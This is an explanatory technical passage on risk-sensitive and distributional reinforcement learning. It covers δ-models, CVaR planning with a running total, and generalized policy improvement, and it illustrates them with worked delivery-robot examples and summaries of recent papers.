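In the first environment, Windy Gridworld, the agent moves around a continuous square while a random wind pushes it towards the corner of whichever quarter it is in. Wiltzer and colleagues trained a δ-model with four atoms on a policy that moves at random. The atoms came to represent distinct futures that ended in different parts of the square. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of four γ-models, which are generative models of the ordinary successor measure. Each γ-model was almost the same as an atom of the δ-model but was trained independently. All four predicted similar occupancies, close to the average over runs.

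The δ-model also predicted how often runs would enter areas that a new reward function penalized. An agent could use these predictions to warn that a policy is likely to break a rule that nobody stated during training.

The pendulum model had 51 atoms. The user's possible goals included keeping the pendulum on the left, avoiding part of its circle and turning in a particular direction. None of these rewards played any part in training. Wiltzer and colleagues compared the predicted return distributions with those from many simulated runs. They also evaluated three alternatives:

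- simulating runs with a learned model of single steps
- an ensemble of γ-models, with one predicted return from each
- a single value equal to the true mean return

The δ-model was substantially more accurate than all three. The step-by-step model could in principle produce the right distribution, but its errors accumulated over long runs. The ensemble did about as well as the true mean, which has no spread. This comparison supports using the new loss, since γ-models already predict long-term behavior well and the ensemble had as many members as the δ-model had atoms.

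In the last test, the δ-model ranked two policies in Windy Gridworld under two new reward functions, by mean return and by CVaR with α = 0.4. It was correct in all four comparisons. For one reward function, the first policy had the higher mean and the second had the higher CVaR. An agent with only expected returns has one ranking for each reward function, so it must be wrong on one of the two criteria when they give different rankings.

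This demonstration involves only two policies and four comparisons, so it doesn't establish how reliable the method is. The number of atoms also limits how well the agent can assess rare events. With four atoms, CVaR at α = 0.4 depends only on the two worst ones, and at any α up to 0.25 it equals the return of the worst. Even with 51 atoms, each represents about 2% of runs, so an accident that happens once in 200 runs has no atom of its own. Wiltzer and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they increased the number of atoms from 5 to 51, but this required more computation.

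### Random rewards and fixed policies

The formula for returns requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state. If the reward is itself random, the occupancy may not contain enough information. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example with four states, in which two runs visit

x₀, x₁, x₂, x₂, x₃, x₃, … and x₀, x₂, x₁, x₁, x₃, x₃, …

The first run visits x₁ at step 1, and the second visits it at steps 2 and 3. If γ ≈ 0.618, then γ = γ² + γ³ and both runs have the same occupancy. Suppose each visit to x₁ gives an independent random reward with mean 0 and variance 1, and all other rewards are 0. The variance of the return is then γ² ≈ 0.38 in the first run and γ⁴ + γ⁶ ≈ 0.20 in the second, where the two random rewards partly cancel out.

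The problem disappears if no run can visit a state twice, which is always true when a run has a fixed number of steps and the state includes the time. A designer can also add the random quantity to the state, which for the delivery robot would mean recording how many crates arrived. But as with running totals, the designer has to add it before training.

The same example shows that an occupancy does not always determine the order of events, so a user who wants food before water may not be able to express this preference through m.

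A δ-model describes only one policy, which is a more serious restriction for a pretrained agent. To evaluate other policies, the agent needs either a separate model for each one or a larger model that takes the policy as an input. The pendulum model alone took 3 million training updates, even though the pendulum's state consists of only an angle and a speed. The pendulum and Windy Gridworld tests don't show whether the method works for a robot with dozens of joints or an agent that sees only camera images.

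### Joint distributions of a few features

An agent has less to learn if it learns the distribution of a few feature totals instead of the occupancy of every state. These totals form the random vector Ψ, and Gimelfarb and colleagues stored its mean and covariance. The full distribution of Ψ gives the return distribution for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and the average of any utility computed from each run's totals. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) had already introduced an agent that learns such joint distributions from images, for several sources of reward, and named the successor representation as a possible extension.

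The theory came later. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first practical algorithms that provably converge for joint distributions in environments with finitely many states. They compared two ways of storing a distribution:

- A categorical representation fixes a set of possible outcomes and learns a probability for each.
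- A particle representation fixes equal probabilities and learns where to place the outcomes, as a δ-model does with its atoms.

A regular grid of fixed outcomes quickly becomes too large as features are added. With 20 values per feature, it has 400 points for two features, 8,000 for three and about 10 trillion for ten. The number of particles needed grows much more slowly. For a common choice of distance, increasing it in proportion to the number of features keeps the error bound the same.

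However, the bound for particles applies when the agent knows the transition probabilities and can sample from them repeatedly. For agents that must learn from experience, Wiltzer and colleagues prove convergence only for the categorical version. With two or more features, the standard proof for that version works only if the algorithm can temporarily assign negative probabilities to some outcomes. It is still unknown whether the particle version converges when the agent learns from experience. The contraction result for exact distributions therefore does not guarantee that training a δ-model will succeed.

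Simulations on 100 random environments showed this trade-off in practice. With two features, the categorical method became much more accurate with more outcomes. The particle method did well with a few particles but gained little from more, apparently because some became stuck in poor positions. With three features, the categorical method could still do better, but it needed many more outcomes. The categorical method may therefore suit a user who cares about two quantities, such as a reward and a safety cost, better than one who wants to choose any reward later.

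### Work since 2024

Most later work on pretraining without rewards still predicts averages. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) introduces a newer kind of generative model for the ordinary successor measure. Each sample from the model is a single future state, which the agent could also reach by following its policy for a random number of steps. Many samples show how often the agent visits each state on average, but not which visits occur in the same run. *ABI* (November 2026) also learns an average, the expected discounted features of a fixed behavior.

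Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, address another kind of uncertainty with an agent that adapts to new transition probabilities as well as new rewards. In a grid environment, it chose the right action 93.6% of the time in unfamiliar combinations of the two, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method. But once the user has specified both, the agent still compares actions by expected return.

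Other methods predict the whole return distribution but need the reward during training, so a user who changed the reward would have to train the agent again. *Value Flows* (2025) includes a test in which the agent should maximize CVaR with α = 0.1 and can avoid a highly variable reward at the end of a chain of states. In this test, ordinary Q-learning quickly found the policy with the best mean but never found the cautious one.

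*Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a distribution of feature totals from recorded behavior. The spread represents the different outcomes an agent could choose, not the effects of chance under one policy. Given a reward, the agent picks the best outcome that is common enough in the data and then acts to produce it. Zhu and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic environments, where the same actions from the same state always lead to the same outcome. In a random environment, the agent could choose an outcome that it can't reliably produce. If an action had returned 11 on half of its runs and 0 on the others, the agent might select the outcome of 11 as if it could guarantee it.

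*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital et al., 2026) is the closest work from that year to the distributional successor measure, and it also uses the occupancies of single runs. It lets the user apply any bounded function f to each run's occupancy, then measures the risk of the resulting scores with entropic utility. In its example, a robot should explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but might break down permanently on the way to the third. A user who accepts risk would send it there, while a cautious one would have it alternate between the two safe rooms. Because f applies to each run, a robot that explored evenly only on average across runs would score badly.

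Santos and colleagues answer such requests by planning, without training an agent in advance. They add the occupancy so far to the state, then use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each action. With enough computation, this comes as close as desired to the best of all policies, including those that need memory. But the agent needs a model it can use to simulate the environment, and it has to plan afresh for every new goal.

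## Can the agent find the best policy for a risk preference, or only rank the ones it has?

With the distributional successor measure, an agent can score its stored policies by any risk measure once the user supplies a reward, but finding the best of all possible policies is a separate problem. For average returns, the agent can approach the best policy by improving its choice in one state at a time, as generalized policy improvement does. For most risk measures, this can fail even if every score is exact, because the best choice in a state depends on how much reward the agent has already collected.

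Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips in a run, and the user cares only about the total number of crates. The first trip delivers 0 or 6 crates with equal probability, whatever the robot does. The robot then returns to the depot and chooses between two roads. The safe road always delivers 4 crates, and the risky road delivers 10 or 0 with equal probability. Without discounting, the four deterministic plans give these equally likely totals:

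| Road after 0 crates | Road after 6 crates | Totals | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4, 4, 10, 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Risky | Risky | 0, 10, 6, 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Safe | Risky | 4, 4, 6, 16 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Risky | Safe | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

A user who judges plans by the worst half of runs should prefer the last plan. After an empty first trip, the run will be in the worst half whichever road the robot takes, so only the average matters, and the risky road has the higher average. After a good first trip, the safe road guarantees a total of 10, while the risky road could leave the robot with 6.

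A memoryless policy, one that depends only on the robot's location, has to act the same way in both cases. If it takes the risky road with probability p, its CVaR is 4 − p, which is at most 4.

The robot may also abandon the best plan partway through, a problem known as time inconsistency. If it reaches the depot with no crates and computes the CVaR of the rest of its run, the safe road scores 4 and the risky road scores 0. It would then take the safe road, even though the plan that was best at the start was to take the risky one.

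Some researchers avoid it by applying the risk measure at every step (a nested risk measure) instead of once to the whole return (a static one). Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that nested measures are easier to plan with but harder to interpret, and often lead to overly cautious behavior. In the example, the worst half of the last plan's runs averages 5, but its nested CVaR is 0 because the worse half of first trips is followed by a gamble whose own worse half delivers nothing.

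### Which goals allow planning one step at a time?

Dynamic programming plans backwards from the last step, picking the best action in each state given the choices it has already fixed for later states. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that, even if it keeps the whole distribution of future returns at every step, this method can optimize a goal exactly only if the user's ranking of distributions meets two conditions. The ranking must satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, and adding the same amount to every return must not reverse the order.

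Independence matters because the agent reaches a given state in only some of its runs, and its choice there has to be right whatever happens in the others. Translation matters because the agent can reach the same state with different amounts of reward already collected.

CVaR satisfies translation but not independence. For the robot that arrives with nothing, the safe road has a CVaR of 4 and the risky road has a CVaR of 0. Mixing each road equally with the runs that end on 10 crates reverses the ranking, because the risky mixture has a CVaR of 5 and the safe mixture has a CVaR of 4.

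A user who wants to maximize the average square root of the total should want the safe road after a bad trip and the risky road after a good one, the reverse of the CVaR user's plan. With nothing delivered so far, the safe road scores 2 and the risky road scores 1.58. With 6 crates delivered, the safe road scores 3.16 and the risky road scores 3.22.

Marthe and colleagues then proved that only the mean and entropic utility have both properties, among measures that vary continuously with the distribution. Independence and continuity together imply that the user maximizes the average of some utility function, and translation rules out all such functions except linear and exponential ones. The exponential works because

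exp(β(c + G)) = exp(βc) · exp(βG),

so the amount c collected so far multiplies the score of every action by the same factor. With β = −0.2, the safe road is worth 4 and the risky road 2.83, whatever happened on the first trip. Each of the four plans in the table is thus best for one of these users, but planning one step at a time finds only the two that ignore the first trip.

The theorem applies to runs of fixed length without discounting. With discounting, even entropic utility no longer qualifies, because later rewards count for less and a single β doesn't work for every step. Marthe and colleagues note that an agent can still optimize it by changing the utility at each step, but its policy then depends on time as well as state.

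Ordinary dynamic programming could already optimize both remaining goals, so predicting whole return distributions does not by itself add to the goals an agent can optimize. Muni and colleagues cite Lim and Malik (2022), who found that several agents that use learned return distributions to choose cautious actions optimize neither the static nor the nested measure. Muni and colleagues also report that a well-known 2015 method, which splits CVaR into a series of one-step problems, does not find the best policy.

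Scoring a fixed policy is much easier. Dynamic programming can compute the variance of its return along with the mean, although it cannot find the policy with the best trade-off between them. There is no known way to compute CVaR exactly from a few such numbers, but an agent can approximate the return distribution by N equally likely values at each step. Marthe and colleagues proved that over H steps the error in the distribution is at most

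H · (range of possible returns) / (2N),

and that the error in CVaR is at most 1/α times as large. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps with a coin-toss reward of 0 or 1 at each. With N = 1,000 the bound on the distribution's error is 2.45, and the actual error was about half of that.

### Adding the running total to the state

The agent can plan for CVaR if its state includes the amount collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011, and it relies on another way of writing CVaR:

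CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }.

Here b is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall from it. Once b is fixed, the agent only has to minimize that average, which requires knowing how much of the target remains.

With a target of 10, the two-trip robot still needs 10 crates after an empty first trip. The average shortfall is then 6 on the safe road and 5 on the risky one, so the robot takes the risky road. After a first trip of 6 crates, it needs 4 more. The average shortfall is then 0 on the safe road and 2 on the risky one, so it takes the safe road. These choices make up the best plan, which has an average shortfall of 2.5, and the formula gives 10 − 2 · 2.5 = 5.

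The agent also has to search for the right target. In this example, every target from 4 to 8 gives a score of 4, and a target of 12 gives 3. A search that compares only neighboring values could stop on the flat stretch and miss the peak at 10.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extended the method to many other goals. They call the running total the stock, c, and update it after each reward r:

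c′ = (c + r) / γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the stock in the same units as future rewards, so the stock plus the remaining return is always a rescaled version of the initial stock plus the whole return. The user can set the initial stock. For CVaR it is −b, so a stock of zero means the agent has just reached its target.

The agent then keeps a return distribution for every combination of state and stock, and improves its choices one step at a time. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that this finds the best policy under three conditions:

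- Indifference to mixtures: if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is also at least as good when the starting point is random.
- Indifference to discounting: multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a preference.
- Lipschitz continuity: a small change in the distribution changes the score at most proportionally.

The first two are enough when the length of a run is limited. They are also necessary, because the method fails in some environments if either is missing. The proof for endless discounted runs needs all three.

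Any goal of the form E[f(c + G)], the average of a utility function f, meets the first condition. It meets the second exactly when some number a between 0 and 1 satisfies

f(γx) = a f(x) + (1 − a) f(0) for every x,

where a must be less than 1 if γ is. This gives the following results for some common goals:

| Goal | f(x) | Runs of limited length | Endless discounted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | x | yes | yes |
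| Smallest shortfall from a target, as for CVaR | min(x, 0) | yes | yes |
| Smallest distance from a target | −\|x\| | yes | yes |
| Smallest squared distance from a target | −x² | yes | no guarantee |
| Highest chance of exceeding a target | 1 if x > 0, else 0 | yes | can fail |

The stock can also have several entries, such as one for food and one for water. The village's rule for single runs, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), then meets all three conditions, because multiplying both totals by γ also multiplies the smaller one by γ. An agent that knows its environment can therefore plan the best policy for the village, including any switch between routes after a start that yields much more of one resource than the other.

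The failure in the last row comes from procrastination. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait a step, and the user wants the highest chance of a positive return. Discounting shrinks a delayed reward but leaves it positive, so waiting one more step always appears as good as collecting now. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of waiting may wait forever and collect nothing.

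Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that any goal that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is the average of some utility, so their guarantee for endless runs covers only goals of that kind. CVaR qualifies only indirectly, through the shortfall from a well-chosen target. With runs of limited length, the method can also optimize some goals that are not the average of any utility, such as one that a policy meets only if its total is certain not to be negative. The researchers leave open whether a best return distribution always exists when all three conditions hold. It is also still unknown whether endless runs require Lipschitz continuity or a weaker condition would do.

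### One agent for every level of caution

Since the stock is part of the state, a user can change the target or the level of caution without retraining the agent. Ávila Pires and colleagues showed this with DηN, a neural network that takes the stock as an extra input and predicts a distribution of remaining returns for each action. The agent picks the action with the highest average f(c + G).

In one test on a small grid, the agent could leave by a safe exit worth 1 or by an exit worth 3, next to cells that carried a penalty of 2 half of the time. The agent was trained 30 times, and each trained agent was run with several values of α. With small values it went to the safe exit, and as α rose it chose the risky exit more often.

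Some runs ended with a return of zero, which is poor at any level of caution. In those runs, errors in the predicted distributions made every action look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Its negative stock grew in magnitude with each division by γ, until no future reward could offset it.

Another test modeled risk-seeking users by using the mean over the best fraction α of runs. The riskiest path on the grid had three coin tosses and gave a total of about 4.5 with probability 1/8 and 0 with probability 1/8. With α = 0.01, the agent reached 4.5 about as often as expected but got 0 in only about 3% of runs. After one failed toss, it could no longer reach the top score, so all actions were equally good for this user. The agent then moved at random and often reached cells with guaranteed rewards. A memoryless policy that always took the riskiest path could not have changed course after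 a failed toss.

They also trained the agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong. One trained agent's average score was within 0.25 of the target for targets from −4 to 2, but it averaged only 2.26 when the target was 4. They shortened the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because, with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a point scored after a minute changes the discounted return by only 0.07.

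The agent learned Pong only when it could reuse its experience. The game does not depend on the stock (the running total), so a recorded step shows what would have happened with any other stock. The agent can relabel each step with many stocks and learn from all of them.

Muni and colleagues make the original method for CVaR easier to learn from. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no reward until the end of a run, and if its value estimates are bounded, the only solution of the recursion is zero everywhere. Muni and colleagues instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall:

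r̃ = max(−c, 0) − max(−(c + r), 0).

With a target of 10 crates, the two-trip robot gets a reward of 6 for delivering 6 crates on its first trip. If it then delivers 10 more by the risky road, it gets a reward of only 4, because crates beyond the target do not reduce the shortfall. Updates based on this reward converge from any bounded starting guess.

The agent rounds the stock to a grid, and its CVaR falls short of the best possible by at most

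(γ / (1 − γ)) · (grid spacing) / α.

With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, this is 380 times the spacing, so very cautious users need a fine grid. In a simulated terrain where each step costs 1 and each crater 10, one training run with 5,000 stock values produced policies for every α from 0.01 to 1. The robot entered fewer craters as α fell and switched to a longer route at an α between 0.5 and 0.6. All the tests used small environments with exact tables.

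Both agents let the user choose a level of caution after training, but they need the reward during training, so a user who changed what counts as a crater would have to retrain the agent.

### What a library of memoryless policies lacks

A pretrained agent has the opposite limitation. It accepts new rewards, but its policies ignore the running total. If crates are the two-trip robot's only feature, training for average returns with a positive weight produces the policy that always takes the risky road, with a CVaR of 3. A negative weight adds the policy that always takes the safe road, with a CVaR of 4. Even if the agent scores both policies accurately, it can't choose the plan with a CVaR of 5, because that plan isn't in its library. A forward-backward agent's policies are also memoryless, so none of them has a CVaR above 4.

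The agent could instead keep a running count of the reward it has collected, called its stock, and switch between stored policies during the run. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that generalized policy improvement still works with this count. In each state, the agent adds its stock to the return distribution of every stored policy and follows the policy with the best score. If the goal meets their conditions, the result is at least as good as every stored policy.

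For the two-trip robot with a target of 10, this means following the risky policy after an empty first trip and the safe policy otherwise, which gives a CVaR of 5. The stored policies need no retraining, because a memoryless policy's return distribution does not depend on the stock. An agent with a distributional successor measure for each policy could compute these distributions for a new reward, and so respond to a new risk preference without further training. Ávila Pires and colleagues did not test this combination.

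Even then, the agent has to choose a target. The stored distributions do not help, because the safe policy scores 4 for every target from 4 to 10. The agent would have to evaluate the combined policy, for example in simulation, to learn that a target of 10 raises the score to 5 and a target of 6 does not.

Switching between stored policies also cannot produce behavior that none of them contains, such as a slow, reliable detour that does not have the best average return under any weights.

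### Acting towards an outcome found in the data

Zhu and colleagues' distributional successor features, which pick the best outcome found in recorded behavior, avoid a fixed library. The agent trains two models without rewards. The outcome model p(ψ | s) describes the discounted feature totals that can follow state s. After a recorded step from s to s′, the agent samples an outcome ψ′ from its model at s′ and treats

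φ(s) + γψ′

as a possible outcome of s. This lets it join pieces of different recorded runs. The other model, the readout policy, gives the action that leads from a state towards a chosen outcome.

Given weights w, the agent looks for the outcome ψ with the highest w·ψ among those with p(ψ | s) above a set minimum. It takes the action that the readout policy gives for that outcome, then repeats the search in the next state. Both models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples in many small steps. The agent can add w to each step to steer the samples towards high rewards, so it does not have to generate many outcomes and compare them.

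The guarantee applies to deterministic environments. Suppose the outcome model's error is at most e, and the search finds an outcome in the top fraction τ of those in the data. Then at most a fraction e + τ of the runs of the recorded behavior from the current state have a higher return than the chosen action's expected return. If there are finitely many states and actions and the data contain every possible transition, the agent finds an optimal policy.

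Zhu and colleagues compared the method with other ways of handling new rewards on twelve simulated tasks, in which a robot crossed mazes, used kitchen appliances or hopped. It scored higher than the forward-backward method and a version of successor features on all twelve. In one medium-sized maze it averaged 631, against 294 for the forward-backward method and 418 for the best other method. At hopping forward, a method that learns a step-by-step model of the environment scored 982, against 566 for the new method. On three further tasks, the data showed only separate parts of the job, such as grasping and placing. The new method succeeded 40% to 66% of the time on these, while two methods that cannot join recorded runs never succeeded.

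In a deterministic environment, the same approach could also help users with non-linear preferences about single runs. If the data contain all three original delivery routes, the outcomes are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). An agent that picked the outcome whose smaller total is largest, instead of the one with the highest w·ψ, would choose (4, 4), and the readout policy would take route B. Over several trips, the agent would have to add the crates already delivered to each outcome before comparing them. Zhu and colleagues use only weighted sums, so this remains untested.

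In random environments, the method is unsuitable for cautious users because it favors actions that can produce lucky outcomes. The two-trip robot would take the risky road after either first trip, even if that road delivered 10 crates only one time in ten. If both roads were equally common in the data, that outcome would make up 5% of the records, and only a higher cutoff would exclude it. Such a cutoff would also exclude rare outcomes that the agent could reliably achieve.

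Zhu and colleagues note that the maze data include random disturbances to the robot's actions, and they take the good results as evidence that the method tolerates some randomness. But a robot in a maze can often correct a disturbed movement at the next step. The agent can't correct a bad draw on the risky road, because a single draw decides the whole delivery.

### Exploring before the reward is known

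Ni, Liu and Lai (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, offer a remedy with a guarantee for random environments. Their agent explores without a reward, and afterwards it can find a nearly optimal policy for the CVaR of any reward. It works as follows:

1. For every state and action, compute an upper bound on how wrong the estimated average shortfall could be for any reward, policy or target. The bound shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.
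2. Explore by always taking the action with the largest bound.
3. Stop when the bound at the starting state falls below εα/3, where ε is the error that the designer will accept in the CVaR.
4. When a reward arrives, estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded runs and plan with the remaining target as part of the state.

Data collected for one α also suffice for any larger α. A designer who explores for α = 0.05 can therefore serve less cautious users without collecting more data.

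For S states, A actions and runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of exploratory runs is at most about

S²AH⁴ / (ε²α²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Ni and colleagues also proved that every method of this kind needs at least about S²AH² / (ε²α) runs in the worst case. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and an error of 1, the upper bound is 400 million runs for α = 1 and 40 billion for α = 0.1.

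The lower bound shows why a more cautious agent needs more runs to learn. Suppose an agent reaches an ordinary task with probability α and otherwise goes to a state that always gives the maximum return. The worst fraction α of runs are then the ones that reach the task, so the CVaR over all runs is the average return on the task. The agent needs 1/α times as many runs as one that always starts at the task to learn it equally well.

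In a test of the method on a 21 × 21 grid, 5% of moves went in the wrong direction. After 30,000 recorded steps, the CVaR computed with the estimated transitions differed from the CVaR under the true transitions by 0.05 for α = 0.05 and by 0.006 for α = 0.95, both within the chosen tolerance of 0.1. The theoretical bound for α = 0.05 would require about 5 quadrillion runs, so at least in this simple grid, the method needs far less data than the bound implies.

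The agent still has to plan again for every new reward, over every combination of state, time step and remaining target. This is feasible for a grid with 441 cells, but a robot with cameras or dozens of joints has too many states to list in a table.
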